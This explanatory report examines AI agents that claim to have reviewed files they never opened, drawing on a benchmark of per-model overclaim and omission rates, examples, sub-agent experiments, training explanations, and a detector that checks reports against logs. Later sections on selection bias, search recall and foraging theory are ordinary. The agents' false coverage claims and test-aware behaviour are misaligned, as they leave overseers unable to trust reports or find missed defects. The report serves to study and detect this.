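| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7 | 22.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two scenarios) | 100 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
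| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0 | 18.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7 | 8.8 | 82.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8 | 65.9 | 75.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 75.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3 | 8.3 | 66.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7 | 13.3 | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |

Grok-4.6 rarely claimed a full review that it had not done, but in two thirds of its incomplete runs it did not mention the gap. An overseer who looked only for false statements would miss these omissions and consider it by far the most honest of these models. When Claude Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it always either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed that there was none. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that the more capable models reported incomplete reviews more honestly.

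Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had seen nearly all of it. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opened one of 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files and wrote that it had read all of them, "not a sample". The only planted defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it had skipped.

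An agent's choice of verb often obscures what it left unread. In another release check, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had done so, but compiling a file does not put its text in the model's context, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" in the backlog, although it had opened only 24 of the 519 files they contained.

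Agents can also write good admissions. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line, and broke the number down by folder. It then identified 113 unread proofs in one folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The one-line test probably understates the problem. Only 19.3% of runs covered every unique line. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs, saw 57% of their lines, and wrote that it had read all 240, which OverclaimBench does not count as an overclaim.

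### What the unread files cost

Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. They could hardly ever infer a defect from the surrounding files.

Runs that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Runs with an omission missed 42.0%, and runs with an overclaim missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for full coverage. The misses came from unread files and the difficulty of the task, not from the overclaim itself, but the overclaim gave the user a reason to stop looking.

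Runs with an admission had the highest miss rate, at 76.8%. Part of the reason is that admissions were especially common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to spot. A simpler reason is that reporting a gap does not fill it. If the agent in the incident archive reports that it left 19,000 files unopened, it has been honest, but its recall is the same as if it had said nothing. The overseer does learn that the search is unfinished and, if the admission is specific, where to continue it.

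Reading every file does not guarantee a good review. In one admission run, Claude Fable 5 saw the file with the disabled fraud alarm but did not report the problem. To study such failures, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step correctly by adding a condition that appears in the standard argument but was missing from the text. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the text. Coverage figures can't reveal this kind of false claim, because the agent did see the text.

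### Whether sub-agents help

One obvious remedy is to divide the reading among several sub-agents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, with three Claude models and three GPT models on the same five scenarios. They told the agent to use sub-agents for substantial parts of the work in half of the runs and to do everything itself in the other half, and all the agents complied.

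| | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Overclaims among incomplete runs | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation increased coverage for every model and raised the share of defects found by about 20 percentage points. However, when a review remained incomplete, the agent was less likely to admit it. Overclaims became less common, but omissions increased by more. For the Claude models, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 65% to 88%. For the GPT models, it was already 95%, and delegation did not reduce it.

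These percentages should be compared with care because the incomplete runs differ between the two conditions. Delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the remaining incomplete reviews may have had smaller gaps that were easier to overlook. In absolute terms, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 with delegation, but admissions also fell, from 66 to 12. An overseer who relied on agents to flag their own gaps would have received almost no warnings.

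The way sub-agents report back may explain some of this, because the main agent may be unable to tell from a sub-agent's final message alone which files the sub-agent skipped. The coverage data combine all the agents' records, so the judge can find an overclaim even when the contradicting evidence was never in the main agent's own context. The user is still misled, but the main agent's fault is that it passed on a claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledges this behavior with sub-agents' claims in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026). Checking sub-agents' findings is not enough to prevent such overclaims. In one successful release check, Claude Fable 5 verified every serious problem that its six sub-agents had reported, but that step could not have revealed a file that none of them had opened.

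### Why an agent might claim a review it did not finish

Smyth and colleagues propose two explanations, both based on how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

One explanation is that graders reward reports that look complete. A grader that sees only the final report cannot distinguish a full review from a convincing description of one, and it may score a report lower for admitting a gap. Training would then discourage agents from admitting gaps. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims that o3, an earlier model, made about its own actions. It blamed graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model trained to simulate the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to that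 output. A judge model gave it higher scores, but its predictions became no more accurate.

The other explanation is that the model learned the wrong goal from tasks that were easy to finish. If every training task was short enough for the model to complete, finishing the work and reporting it finished always went together, so the reward could not favour one over the other. A model that had learned only to report completion would have behaved perfectly throughout training. The difference would show once a task was long or tedious enough that claiming to have finished took much less effort than finishing.

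The explanations have different remedies. If graders are at fault, they should compare the report with the transcript. If the training tasks were too easy, developers should add tasks that agents often leave unfinished. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, and both could be true.

The best evidence about remedies comes from OpenAI, which says it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Nobody ran OverclaimBench on the same models without that training, so the result does not show that the training failed. A model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one.

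A more ordinary explanation is that the agent loses track of what it has read, for example when a tool cuts off most of a long output and the agent does not notice. If it then makes a false claim about its reading, it has overclaimed without any incentive to mislead. Deliberately avoiding particular files is a separate problem, which OverclaimBench does not test for.

### How far the results carry over

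Smyth and colleagues deliberately made their scenarios demanding, with large folders and evidence for defects spread across several files, partly because simpler material did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. There were only five scenarios, and rates varied a good deal between them, so the 67.9% and 80.4% figures do not estimate how often agents in general skip files or mislead their users.

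Another objection is that selective reading can be the right approach. A sensible person planning two weeks of work from a backlog would probably start from the index and open only the items that looked urgent. This is a good reason not to treat the 67.9% as a failure rate, but it is a weaker defence of the misleading reports, because an agent that reads selectively can say so in a sentence. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read about 100 files in full and covered the other 120 or so with targeted searches, and the judge counted this as an admission.

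Omissions are more open to dispute than overclaims. In a security audit, GPT-5.6 Terra listed the areas it had reviewed but did not mention 25 files it had never opened. It had read all four files with planted defects, though it reported only two of the defects. Some readers would consider its list a fair statement of scope. Even if omissions are not counted, more than half of the incomplete reviews contained explicit false claims.

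Figures from ordinary use depend heavily on what researchers count. Zhang looked for agents overstating their success in SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, and in Transluce's own sessions. Severe cases made up 1.8% of the SWE-chat set and 0.1% of the Transluce set. Yang and colleagues checked one report from each of 435 SWE-chat sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%).

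Most of the gap between 1.8% and 37.2% probably comes from how serious a case had to be to count. Zhang's figure covers only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as deploying untested code, while Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim about the work. Neither study specifically measured whether agents disclosed unread files. Both studies may also have missed omissions, which Zhang found harder to catch than active misbehaviour because the judge has to read the whole transcript to establish that something never happened.

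Agents may also behave better when they know they are being tested. Smyth and colleagues avoided wording that would suggest a test, and they note that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates are higher than the measured ones. This concern is more serious with newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

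The same post gives an example of a persuasive false report. Automated graders had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's account of them, peralice at first concluded that the graders were faulty, but the model had misstated the numbers its code used. This tentative evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

### What developers report

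Developers now check models for false claims that a task is complete before release, and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores such claims in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found when GPT-5.6 worked on code.

In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 overclaimed in 39% of all its runs. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports a much lower rate for a different task: Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Because the tasks differ, Fable 5's two figures can both be right, but an overseer should not assume that a model which describes its code honestly will be as honest about which files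 it read.

Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Those tests pressured the model to mislead, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench overclaimed without such pressure.

### Checking the report against the record

An overseer who has the agent's records can check its report with another model. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in a report and compare it with the record of the work. They guided it with a list of common kinds of false claim, drawn from cases where an agent conceded after a user challenged it. Overstated success was the most common kind, at 69.3% of the claims they classified.

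FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 score of 93% on 419 real reports. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports.) The same model scored about 13 points lower when Yang and colleagues gave it the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. A list of what to look for is therefore a better check than a general request to find problems.

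An agent's claims about coverage are easier to check than most if it gives numbers. The overseer of the incident archive could require the agent to state how many reports it searched (20,000), how many matched (1,500), how many it opened (1,000) and how many it left unopened (19,000). A short script could then compare each number with the reading log, which it could not do with a claim such as "I carefully reviewed the archive".

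## How the part that was read can misrepresent the whole

An agent can describe its coverage honestly and still leave the overseer with a false picture of the archive. Of the 1,000 incident reports the agent read, 160 (16%) describe an injury. If 95 of the 19,000 unread reports also describe one, the true total is 255, the agent's recall is 63%, and only 1.3% of the reports in the archive describe an injury. An overseer who assumed that the reports the agent read were typical would overestimate the injury rate more than twelvefold.

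This is selection bias, which is error caused by a systematic difference between what the agent read and what it did not read. Here the regex caused it. Selection bias and low coverage can each occur without the other.

If a program had picked 1,000 reports at random, or 5% of the archive, about 13 would have described an injury. The count would rarely have fallen outside the range of 6 to 20, so the overseer would have had a good estimate of the injury rate, somewhere between 0.6% and 2%. Suppose an agent instead reads 19,000 reports and skips only the folder of 1,000 reports from the company's clinic, which contains 200 of the 255 injuries. The agent has read 95% of the archive, but only 0.3% of the reports it read describe an injury, less than a quarter of the true rate.

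### What the read reports establish by themselves

An overseer who refuses to assume anything about the unread reports can still set limits on the injury rate. Surveys have the same problem when people do not reply, and Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that missing replies still allow bounds on the figure for the whole population. The method in Manski (2003), *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, is to fill in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways. If none of the 19,000 unread reports describes an injury, the archive contains 160, or 0.8%. If all of them do, it contains 19,160, or 95.8%. In general, where f is the share of items read,

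lowest possible rate = f × (rate among the items read)

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + (1 − f)

The distance between the limits is the unread share, here 95 percentage points. Reading the same 1,000 reports more carefully would not narrow it. The overseer needs either more reading or an assumption about the unread reports:

| Assumption about the unread reports | Injuries in the archive | Injury rate | Recall |
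|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 to 19,160 | 0.8% to 95.8% | 0.8% to 100% |
| At most 16% describe an injury | 160 to 3,200 | 0.8% to 16% | 5% to 100% |
| At most 16% of the 500 unopened matches do, and at most 1% of the other 18,500 | 160 to 425 | 0.8% to 2.1% | 38% to 100% |

The true figures (1.3% and 63%) fall within the range in every row, but the narrower ranges depend on guesses. The 16% limit would be wrong, for example, if clerks recorded most injuries with a numerical code that the regex did not cover. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Assuming that the unread reports are just like the read ones shrinks the range to a single number, 16%, which is wrong, and no one could detect the mistake from the 1,000 reports alone.

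### Meng's identity

The bounds show how wrong an estimate could be. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) identifies what determines an estimate's actual error. The work began when an agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records covering 80% of a population.

For each incident report, R is 1 if the agent read it and 0 if not, and G is 1 if the report describes an injury and 0 if not.

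1. The injury rate among the reports read is the average of R × G over the whole archive, divided by the average of R. Here that is 0.008 / 0.05 = 0.16.
2. The error is this rate minus the true rate, which is the average of G. Over a common denominator, it equals (average of R × G − average of R × average of G) / average of R. The numerator is the covariance of R and G, a measure of how strongly reading and injury go together.
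3. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), where f, the average of R, is the share read.

Dividing by f then gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being read and being relevant, and σ is the standard deviation of G. In the archive, 0.301 × 4.359 × 0.1122 = 0.147, which is the gap between 16% and 1.3%. The identity is exact for any way of choosing what to read, provided the agent judges correctly what it reads.

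It puts the three ways of reading the archive on one scale:

| What the agent reads | Injury rate in that part | Error, percentage points | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reports at random | about 1.3% | typically 0.35 either way | typically 0.007 either way |
| 1,000 reports that match the regex | 16% | +14.7 | 0.30 |
| 19,000 reports, all but the clinic's | 0.3% | −1.0 | −0.38 |

Choosing items at random keeps ρ tiny whatever the question is, typically about 1/√(N − 1) for a collection of N items. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this follows from the sampling design, so the analyst does not have to assume it.

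The agent that skipped the clinic's folder had the strongest correlation of the three, but reading 95% of the archive cut the middle factor from 4.36 to 0.23. Even so, its error is nearly three times the typical error of the random 5%. It would have done better than the random sample only if the magnitude of ρ had been below about 0.13. In an archive of 20 million reports, that threshold would fall to about 0.004, because random sampling makes ρ shrink as the collection grows, while a regex selects the same way at any size. A sample that covers 99% of the population will be nearly right, but even a small bias is very hard to overcome in a large sample that falls well short of that. A blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), warns against assuming that a sample must be nearly right once it approaches the whole population.

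Meng calls this effect the Law of Large Populations. In a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. Even a correlation that small would make answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same analysis to a 2024 election poll in which states with bigger samples had bigger errors.

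Meng's effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen items that would give an equally accurate estimate. For the agent's 1,000 reports from the incident archive, it is about 0.6. An estimate from a single random report could only be 0% or 100%, but its typical error would be 11 percentage points, which is smaller than the agent's error of 14.7.

Yet the correlation of 0.30 is also why the search worked. A random 1,000 reports would have included about 13 injuries, and the agent found 160. If the agent's 1,000 reports had included all 255 injuries, the correlation would have been about 0.50, the highest possible here, and the estimate of the injury rate would have been even worse. Meng points out that data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. An overseer should therefore want an agent to search with a strong bias, but should not use the reports it read to judge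 how common injuries are.

An overseer cannot use the identity to correct the error from the read reports alone, because the correlation depends on how many injuries the unread reports contain. The correlation of 0.30 can be calculated here only because the example fixes the total at 255.

### Reweighting and the reports no pattern can reach

Survey designers often give some people a higher chance of selection than others, then correct for it afterwards. The standard correction comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It uses each item's inclusion probability, the chance that the item had of entering the sample. An item with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten items, so it counts ten times. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* gives the formula as

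estimated total = Σ yₖ / πₖ

where yₖ is the value for item k (here 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise), πₖ is its inclusion probability, and the sum runs over the items in the sample.

Suppose the agent chose its 1,000 reports at random from the 1,500 that matched. Each matching report had a two-in-three chance of being read, so each injury found counts as 1.5, and the estimate is 160 × 1.5 = 240. This accounts for the 500 matching reports the agent didn't read, but not for the 18,500 reports without a search word, which had no chance of being selected. The estimate would be 240 however many injuries those reports contained. If they contain the remaining 15, it is 15 too low.

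Ordinary surveys have this problem on a small scale. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) notes that the theory requires everyone to have some chance of responding, but most surveys include a few "hardcore nonrespondents" who effectively have none. In the incident archive, 92.5% of the reports had no chance of being read. According to *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018), extending an estimate to such items rests on subjective belief instead of evidence. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) concludes that a correction needs more information about the unread items, which a random sample of them would supply.

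Even among the matches, the method works only if a program draws the reports at random. If an agent instead opens the first 1,000 reports on the list, the last 500 also have an inclusion probability of zero.

### Blair and Maron's lawyers

How much a word search misses depends on how people write. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how much was missed in a real lawsuit. A company's lawyers were preparing its defence, using an IBM system called STAIRS to search the full text of just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

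Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and the software, turned each request into queries and sent the lawyer copies of what they found. The lawyer graded every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for further searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each point. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they believed it had reached 75%.

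Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so samples of the whole database would have had to be enormous. Instead, they drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing that these were not their own search results. Blair and Maron calculated recall for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. They did not count relevant documents elsewhere in the database, so their recall figures are upper limits.

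Average precision was 79%, and average recall was 20%. Only one of the 40 searches reached the lawyers' target of 75% recall. The worst found 2.8% of the relevant documents, although every document it retrieved was relevant.

The lawyers did not notice that documents were missing because they saw only what the searches returned. About four in five of those documents were useful, which told them about precision but not about recall. Blair and Maron tested whether high precision had made the lawyers satisfied, but the result was inconclusive. Searches that a lawyer accepted at the first attempt had an average precision of 85.4%, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the overall average. They also point out that people recognise things far better than they recall them. The lawyers graded documents with almost perfect consistency when they received the same ones twice, but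 they could not list from memory what was missing. An overseer who checks the agent's 160 injury reports is in the same position, because all 160 are correct and checking them does not reveal that another 95 are missing.

The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with relevant names. Most of the documents they missed used other words, such as "event", "situation" or "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". People who were critical wrote "accident", while people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". A search for "accident" would therefore favour the critics' side of the story. The same could happen in the incident archive if supervisors who fear blame write "he went home early".

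Such wording is hard to predict. One request included the key phrase "trap correction", but Blair and Maron found relevant documents that called the same thing "wire warp" and others that called it the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and documents about tests in another city called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron stopped searching after more than 40 hours because they ran out of time.

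Narrowing a search made it miss more relevant documents. A single common word could return over 10,000 documents, so the paralegals required several words at once. Blair and Maron illustrate the effect with made-up probabilities. If a searcher thinks of a word with probability 0.6 and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7, the search finds 42% of the relevant documents. Requiring a second word, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, cuts this to 12.6%. With five words and every probability at 0.7, the search finds 2.8%. The calculation exaggerates the loss because it treats the words as independent, and words on one subject tend to occur together. But requiring more words still lowers the share found, and agents narrow their searches in the same way when they pipe one grep command into another.

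Blair and Maron answer the objection that the searchers were at fault, and that better queries would have found the documents, by comparing it to selling someone a combination lock and leaving them to find the combination. The study, which included finding what the searches had missed, took eight people, six months and almost half a million dollars. Having a lawyer search instead of a paralegal did not clearly help. On five requests, average recall was 15.2% for the lawyer and 10.7% for the paralegal, a difference that could easily be chance.

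For one request, Blair and Maron found 26 useful words and phrases beyond the three that the paralegals had used. A current language model could write a regex with thirty synonyms and common misspellings in seconds, which should find many of the documents that say "event" or "difficulty". But the regex would not include "Roman circle method", because nobody could guess that phrase without first reading a document that uses it.

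### Why pattern search does well in recent tests

An alternative to grep is embedding search, also called vector search. It converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can connect "he was taken to hospital" with a query about injuries. But several studies in 2026 found that agents did better with grep.

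In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 116 questions about long chat histories using either grep or embedding search. When results went straight into the context window, grep scored higher in all ten combinations of model and harness, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When the harness saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten.

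Grep's win in every combination of the first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In a second experiment, Sen and colleagues again used the full chat histories and put results straight into the context window, but embedding search scored higher in five of nine combinations. Half of the combinations in the first experiment used a custom harness that, as they describe it, starts each run with fifteen passages from an embedding search. An agent that then continues with grep has already seen some of the wording it needs to search for.

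Sen and colleagues suggest that grep did well because the answers were often exact dates, counts or stated preferences, which a pattern can match. They do not claim that grep is better in general, and they expect different results where the evidence is rarely literal, as in summaries of scientific work.

In *GrepSeek*, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with commands such as grep. It averaged 0.523 across eight question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.495 for the best agent that used embedding search. It was significantly worse on one of them, PopQA (0.486 against 0.510), where an accented letter could prevent a match. Nearly all its searches were for exact strings, so it had little protection against variant spellings.

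The most useful result for an overseer comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. They compared agents with the same model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus:

| | Embedding search | Command-line search |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 45% | 73% |
| Relevant documents that appeared in the run, average | 56.7% | 28.0% |
| Runs in which at least one relevant document appeared | 74% | 70% |

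The agent with command-line tools gave far more correct answers but found half as many of the relevant documents. Most of these questions have one to four relevant documents. Li and colleagues explain that once the agent had found a useful document, it could search within it, check details and follow up names. One good document may be enough for a question with a single answer.

These results are therefore compatible with Blair and Maron's. The benchmarks mainly measure whether an answer is correct, but the lawyers wanted nearly all of the relevant documents, as does the company that asks for every injury report. For that purpose, the drop from 56.7% to 28.0% matters more than the rise in accuracy. Accuracy fell, however, when Li and colleagues enlarged the collection with irrelevant documents. A stronger agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 13.6 percentage points when the collection doubled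 from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, and at 400,000 it answered only 37.5% of the questions. Blair and Maron similarly attributed the good results of earlier word-search tests to their small collections, which had fewer than 760 documents.

Searching the incident archive with embeddings would still introduce selection bias. The search ranks every report, but the agent sees only the top of the ranking, and reports about safety training might rank above a vaguely worded injury report. Embedding and regex searches miss different reports, which is a good reason to use both.

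### File order and chunk boundaries

Bias can also enter after the search has matched the right items. Grep prints matches in the order they occur in the files, without ranking them by relevance. Salemi and colleagues found that their agent consistently added the command head, which keeps only the first few lines of output. By the end of training, the agent kept about ten lines. In one of their examples, a common keyword matched early passages that were less authoritative than later ones.

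If the company numbers its incident reports by date, an agent that opens the first 1,000 of 1,500 matches reads the oldest ones. It might conclude that most injuries involve a machine the company scrapped years ago. Shuffling the list before cutting it removes this bias and also gives every match a known probability of being read, which is required for reweighting.

The same thing happens inside a file when the agent reads only its opening lines. An incident form may begin with the place, the weather and the equipment, and mention a broken wrist near the end. An agent that samples the first three lines of every report will find only the injuries the writer put first, which are probably the serious ones.

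Chunking can lose items even when the agent sends every chunk to a sub-call. Suppose one chunk ends with "A pallet fell from the rack where Marta was working" and the next begins with "She is expected back in three weeks." Together, these sentences describe an injury, but a model that sees only one of them may reasonably not flag it. The report would then be missing from the list of injuries even though coverage is 100%. Long reports are the most likely to straddle a boundary, so if serious injuries produce longer reports, the agent will miss them more often. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by a few sentences prevents most such losses, but it cannot help when the two facts are in different files.

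Li and colleagues provide some evidence on scattered facts, though they did not study chunk boundaries. In a larger comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the command-line agent correctly answered 176 questions that the embedding-search agent did not. On these questions, the embedding-search agent had most often found only some of the relevant documents (83 questions). It had found all of them on 59 and none on 34.

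### Previews and guesses

Agents often choose what to open from a preview, such as a title and a few lines of text. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested how much the preview matters. They ran a GPT-5.4 agent on 100 difficult questions with three commercial web search services, keeping the instructions and the page reader the same.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
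|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions where the previews already supported the right answer | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions where the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The agent answered only 10 questions correctly with all three services, and 44 with at least one. An overseer who compared only the scores would miss this difference and think the services interchangeable. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, since Selvam and Ghosh ran each service once. Brave's previews were also much longer, which may explain why they supported the right answer more often.

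Previews can mislead. In one case, the agent was asked how many seasons of a television contest Blake Shelton had won within a certain period. One preview listed the five relevant seasons, but others nearby repeated his lifetime total of nine. The agent answered nine without opening a page. In the incident archive, a report titled "Routine ladder inspection" might describe a fall in its eighth line. An agent that chooses reports by title would not open it, even if the regex had matched it.

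The model first has to guess what to look for, as GPT-5 did when it tried "La Union" in the beauty pageant riddle. Sen and colleagues point out that grep returns nothing if the agent never thinks of a distinctive string that occurs in the text. Guessing where to look carries the same risk. In the OpenSSH audits, GPT-5.4 focused on the pre-login code, so it had little chance of finding a flaw that started elsewhere.

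Models can also search for an answer they already suspect. When Salemi and colleagues prepared training examples, the model that wrote the example searches knew the right answers, so the researchers prevented this by barring it from using an answer, or another name for it, as a search term. An agent at work has no such restriction. If it suspects that forklifts cause most of the company's injuries, it can search for "forklift", find many forklift injuries, and report its suspicion as confirmed.

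Guesses of this kind distort the kinds of injuries found as well as their number. A model asked for words about injuries will readily suggest "fracture", "burn" and "bleeding", but may be less likely to suggest gradual hearing loss or a driver feeling faint in the heat. The 160 reports on the agent's list would then include too many sudden accidents and too few slow harms. A company that used the list to plan its safety spending would prioritize gloves over ear protection.

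## Foraging models of when to leave a source

What an agent reads depends partly on its search terms, the order of its files, and when it gives up on a source. Partway through a results list, it can open another file, try a different search, or stop. Ecologists have studied a similar decision since the 1970s, which is when an animal feeding on one bush should move to the next. They call the bush a patch, a bounded place that yields less as the animal searches it. For an agent, a patch may be a folder, a results list, or one long file.

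### The marginal value theorem

In 1976, the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, the standard answer to when a foraging animal should leave a patch of food. According to the theorem, the animal gets the most food per hour if it leaves each patch when its current rate of gain falls to the best average rate it can achieve overall, counting travel time between patches.

The derivation is short if all patches are alike. Let g(t) be the animal's total gain after time t in a patch, and T the travel time to the next one. Each round of travelling and feeding takes t + T, so the average rate is

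R(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

This is highest where its derivative is zero:

[g′(t)(t + T) − g(t)] / (t + T)² = 0

which simplifies to

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

The left side is the current rate of gain and the right side is the average rate. Staying raises the average while the current rate is above it and lowers the average once the current rate falls below it.

Suppose a patch holds ten items and g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/10)). The current rate is then e^(−t/10), which starts at one item per unit of time and falls steadily. For an agent, the unit might be one tool call. Putting this into the condition gives 10e^(t/10) = t + T + 10, which a computer can solve for t:

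| Travel time T | Time of leaving t | Share of the patch taken | Rate on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 34% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 58% | 0.42 |
| 20 | 15.1 | 78% | 0.22 |

An optimal forager therefore leaves much of each patch behind, and leaves more when travel takes less time. If the forager with a travel time of 5 stayed until it had taken 90% of each patch, it would collect 24% fewer items per unit of time. An agent can usually move on very quickly, because it can open the next file with one tool call.

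*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation for patches of different kinds. The best forager leaves each kind when its rate of gain falls to the same level, so it stays longer in rich patches and may skip poor ones. A rare patch with only four items on the same curve would at first yield 0.4 items per unit of time, which is below the average of 0.42 for a travel time of 5. A forager that recognised such a patch would therefore skip it.

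### Information foraging and scent

*Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applies foraging theory to people looking for information. It weighs the value of what people learn against the time and effort they spend getting it. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) divides the theory into three kinds of model. Patch models describe how people divide their time among clusters of information, diet models describe which items they pursue, and scent models describe how they judge a source's value from cues they see before opening it, such as the words in a link.

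An agent gets its scent from file names, previews and matching lines. Unlike the yield so far, scent concerns the items the agent has not yet read, so it can help the agent decide when to leave. But scent can mislead. For example, a report titled "Routine ladder inspection" might describe a fall.

In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue that generative AI is turning people from foragers into farmers, who plant a prompt and harvest the result. If they prompt a search agent, the agent still has to forage, and they receive its answer without seeing which sources it left early.

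### Rules that do not require the average

Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, points out that Charnov's theorem identifies the right moment to leave but not how an animal could recognise it. The theorem assumes a smooth, predictable gain, whereas real prey turns up one item at a time and partly by chance. An animal in an unfamiliar place also doesn't know the best average rate, as Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Fishing for the Right Words*, note. They describe several simpler rules that biologists have proposed, and the conditions that suit each one. With Bayesian updating added, the main rules are these:

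| Rule | When the forager leaves | Where it works well | Trace in a reading log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | after a set amount of searching | items fall at random across patches | the same amount read in every source, whatever it yielded |
| Fixed count | after a set number of finds | every patch holds the same number | the same number of finds in every source, with a find as the last item read |
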